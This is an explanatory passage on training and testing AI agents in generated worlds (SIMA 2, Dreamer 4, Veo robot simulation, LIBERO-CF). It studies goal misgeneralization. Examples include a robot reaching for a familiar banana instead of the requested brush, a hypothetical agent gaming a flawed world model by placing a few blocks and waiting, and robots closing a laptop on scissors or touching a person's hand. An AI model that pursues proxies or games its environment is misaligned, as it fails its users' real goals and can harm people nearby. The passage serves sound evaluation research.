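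There is less evidence about agents in Genie 4. Hadsell and colleagues summarise its advances as sound, physics, human motion and steering by Gemini models, and none of these is a result about agents. The robotics experiment described in the previous section doesn't test an agent either, because Gemini's plan steers the video.

### What SIMA 2 brings from language

XLand's agents started from random weights. They learned what "near" and "purple" meant only because reward depended on it, so any generality they had came from their training tasks and the design of their network. SIMA 2 started from a model that already had concepts of houses, tomatoes and campfires. It can follow instructions in French, German or Chinese although its gameplay data was in English, and it interprets an axe emoji and a tree emoji as "chop down a tree".

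Varied tasks alone can't explain SIMA 2's success in new worlds. Only one of its ten training environments was new since SIMA 1, yet it did far better than SIMA 1 in unseen games. Most of the gain must have come from something other than a wider range of games, such as Gemini, the reinforcement learning or the additional data.

Language pretraining isn't sufficient either. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. These models had to produce keyboard and mouse commands in an unfamiliar format, so their low scores may reflect difficulty with the controls more than with the goals. To measure the effect of variety, researchers could train copies of the same Gemini model on equal amounts of gameplay from one, three and ten games, and test them in ASKA.

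In one demonstration, a user told a combination of Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 to do the opposite of everything it was told from then on. When the user said "go right", it went left, and when told to jump, it stayed on the ground. This suggests that an agent of this kind can follow the meaning of an instruction even when it goes against habit. However, this is a single example, and Gemini Pro was turning the user's words into instructions for SIMA 2, which may simply have received "go left".

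Pretraining can give an agent proxies as well as concepts. A language model has learned to associate lollipops with candy stores, so an agent built on it may head for the store before looking for the lollipop. This helps when the lollipop is out of sight, but an agent that went to the store with the lollipop in plain view on the other side of the street would be pursuing a proxy or running a heuristic.

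### Learning Minecraft inside a model of Minecraft

SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3 ended with tests in other generated worlds. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested their agent in the real environment. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never touched the game during training. Training had three phases:

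1. A world model trains on the recordings.
2. The network learns to imitate players on 20 tasks, and to predict when each task earns a reward.
3. The agent practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning, with the predicted reward in place of a real one.

Two precautions keep the world model's predictions from unrealistically favoring the agent. The part of the network that predicts the next frame can't access the task, so the agent can influence the world only through its actions. The world model also doesn't train on the recordings selected because a player completed a task. Suppose players who attack a certain monster win 20% of the time, but the selected recordings contain only wins. A world model trained on those recordings would predict a win every time, and the agent would learn to attack whenever it could.

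Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting with no items. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A comparison agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and learned only by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest steps.

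Dreamer 4's world model is accurate enough for this to work. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the larger version of Oasis, the Minecraft imitation. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change wrongly.

The failures in Oasis show how an agent could learn the wrong goal in a generated world. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that nobody had built. An agent learning to build walls there might learn to place three blocks and wait for the rest to appear. It would look competent in Oasis but leave the wall unfinished in the real game.

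None of these results comes from a test in which the stated goal and a proxy called for different actions. The agent received its tasks in a fixed sequence that leads towards diamonds, so an agent that had learned to do whatever usually comes next in Minecraft would often appear to follow the prompts. Asking for more sticks just when the agent has everything it needs for an iron pickaxe would help to show whether it is following the prompt or the usual sequence.

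### Robot policies in a video model

Generated tests are attractive because a real robot's mistake can break things or hurt someone. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The model predicts what a two-armed robot's four cameras will see, given their current images and the robot's next positions. The policy responds to the predicted images with new movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot succeeded.

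The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The first test covered eight versions of a policy and 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

To measure errors in ranking, the team used a score that penalises a wrong order more when the real difference is large:

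$$\text{MMRV} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, \left|R_i - R_j\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy or condition $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real rates in four conditions are 80%, 70%, 50% and 20%, and the simulator swaps only the first two. Those two conditions each contribute 0.1, so the score is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

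In the second test, the team altered the opening picture with an image editor, then rebuilt the altered scenes with real objects. The four changes were a different background, an added small soft toy, an added large soft toy, and an added unfamiliar object that the robot was told to use. For the best policy, the ranking error across these changes was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. Four conditions are not many for a correlation, but the simulator's predictions correctly ranked the unfamiliar object as the hardest change and the toys as the easiest.

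The failures with unfamiliar objects are the closest these studies come to testing whether an agent pursues its stated goal or a proxy. In one generated scene, the robot had to put a pink brush in a bowl, but it reached for a banana, the object in the original version of the task. The team says a significant portion of this policy's failures were of this kind but gives no count.

This could be goal misgeneralization, with "use the familiar object" as the proxy, or the policy may not have recognised the brush. Removing the banana would help distinguish the two. If the robot then picked up the brush, it would have been able to do so before but gone for the banana instead. If it still failed, its difficulty would be with the brush.

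The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. When told to close a laptop, the robot closed it on a pair of scissors, and when told to grab a red block, it touched a person's hand. Both happened again when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props. In each case the robot followed the instruction, but the instruction left out something the user cared about. Video models still have trouble with small objects and contact, and in one generated clip an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

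### Success without reading the instruction

A robot policy may succeed without using its instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained on camera images alone succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that images of the table were usually enough to guess the task. XLand avoided this problem by combining the same world with many goals.

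*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) applies that idea to robots in a conventional simulator rather than a generated world. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, tests whether a robot pursues the stated goal or a familiar alternative. It keeps a familiar scene but gives the robot a different instruction that is also feasible there. Policies often repeated the behaviour they had learned for the scene and went to objects they had seen often in training, regardless of the instruction.

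To fix this, the researchers run a second branch without the instruction and amplify the difference between the two. Suppose the policy favours the banana over the brush by 60% to 40% with the instruction, and by 90% to 10% without it. The instruction has shifted the policy towards the brush, and amplifying that shift enough would make it choose the brush.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies with the opposite failure, in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement. If "pick up the cup" always meant reaching to the left in training, the robot may reach left even when the cup is on the right. Such a policy responds to its instruction, so changing the instruction wouldn't expose the problem. The test has to keep the instruction and change the world. The paper also criticises the remedy above for mixing two effects of the instruction, one on how the policy interprets the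 image and one directly on its movements. Amplifying both could strengthen the familiar movement too.

### The same instruction in two worlds

A paired-world test would keep the instruction fixed and change only the suspected cue. For example, after practicing in candy stores, SIMA 2 might treat "find the lollipop" as "go to the candy store". In both test worlds, the lollipop lies in plain view on a bench on the left side of a street. In the first world, the candy store is behind the bench and a florist is across the street. In the second, the two shops are swapped. An agent pursuing the stated goal should go left both times, because the lollipop and the route to it are the same. An agent drawn to the candy store should go right in the second world.

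Swapping any two shops might confuse an agent a little, so the test needs a second set of pairs with shops that have nothing to do with lollipops. With 100 pairs of each kind, the results might be:

| Shops that trade places | Reaches the lollipop before the swap | After the swap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy store and florist | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| Bookshop and florist | 88 | 83 | 5 |

The candy store's own effect is then 28 − 5 = 23 percentage points, though chance could plausibly move that figure by about a dozen points either way. If the agent ends up at the candy store in most of the extra failures, the store attracts it, but if it ends up all over the street, the new arrangement probably just disorients it.

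The judge should be independent of the agent's training, so the Gemini model that scored SIMA 2's practice would be a poor choice. The best judges would be people who are asked a simple question, such as which side of the street the agent ended up on, without being told what the test is for. The agent's recorded key presses could serve as a second check.

Making the pairs is harder in a generated world than in XLand. The Gemini Robotics Team's edited pictures show that one can change a single feature of the opening frame, but the video model generates everything that comes into view later. It may well put lollipops in the candy store's window, in which case an agent that goes there has followed its instruction. Testers could explore both worlds before the agent does and discard any pair with a second lollipop. They should also run each world several times.

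No study appears to have run such a test inside a generated world, but newer systems would make it easier. In *AgentGarten* (2026), ordinary code tracks every object and enforces the rules, and a neural network only draws the picture that the agent sees, so a tester could swap two shops by changing two lines of code. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a related approach that turns one real robot task into many controllable simulations.

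*AgentGarten* has so far used its worlds to improve agents rather than to examine their goals. Pretrained agents play, review each round and write playbooks for later agents. In hide and seek, they were building shelters by the fourth round and crossing ramps by the tenth. Readers can learn from a playbook what a ramp was for, which nobody could establish for the ramp improvised in XLand. But agents in a well-known earlier hide-and-seek experiment also built shelters and used ramps, and a pretrained model may have learned about those tricks from accounts of that experiment. If the rules were changed so that shelters no longer hid anyone, and the agents were told, their behavior would show whether they build shelters to hide or because they associate shelters with the game.
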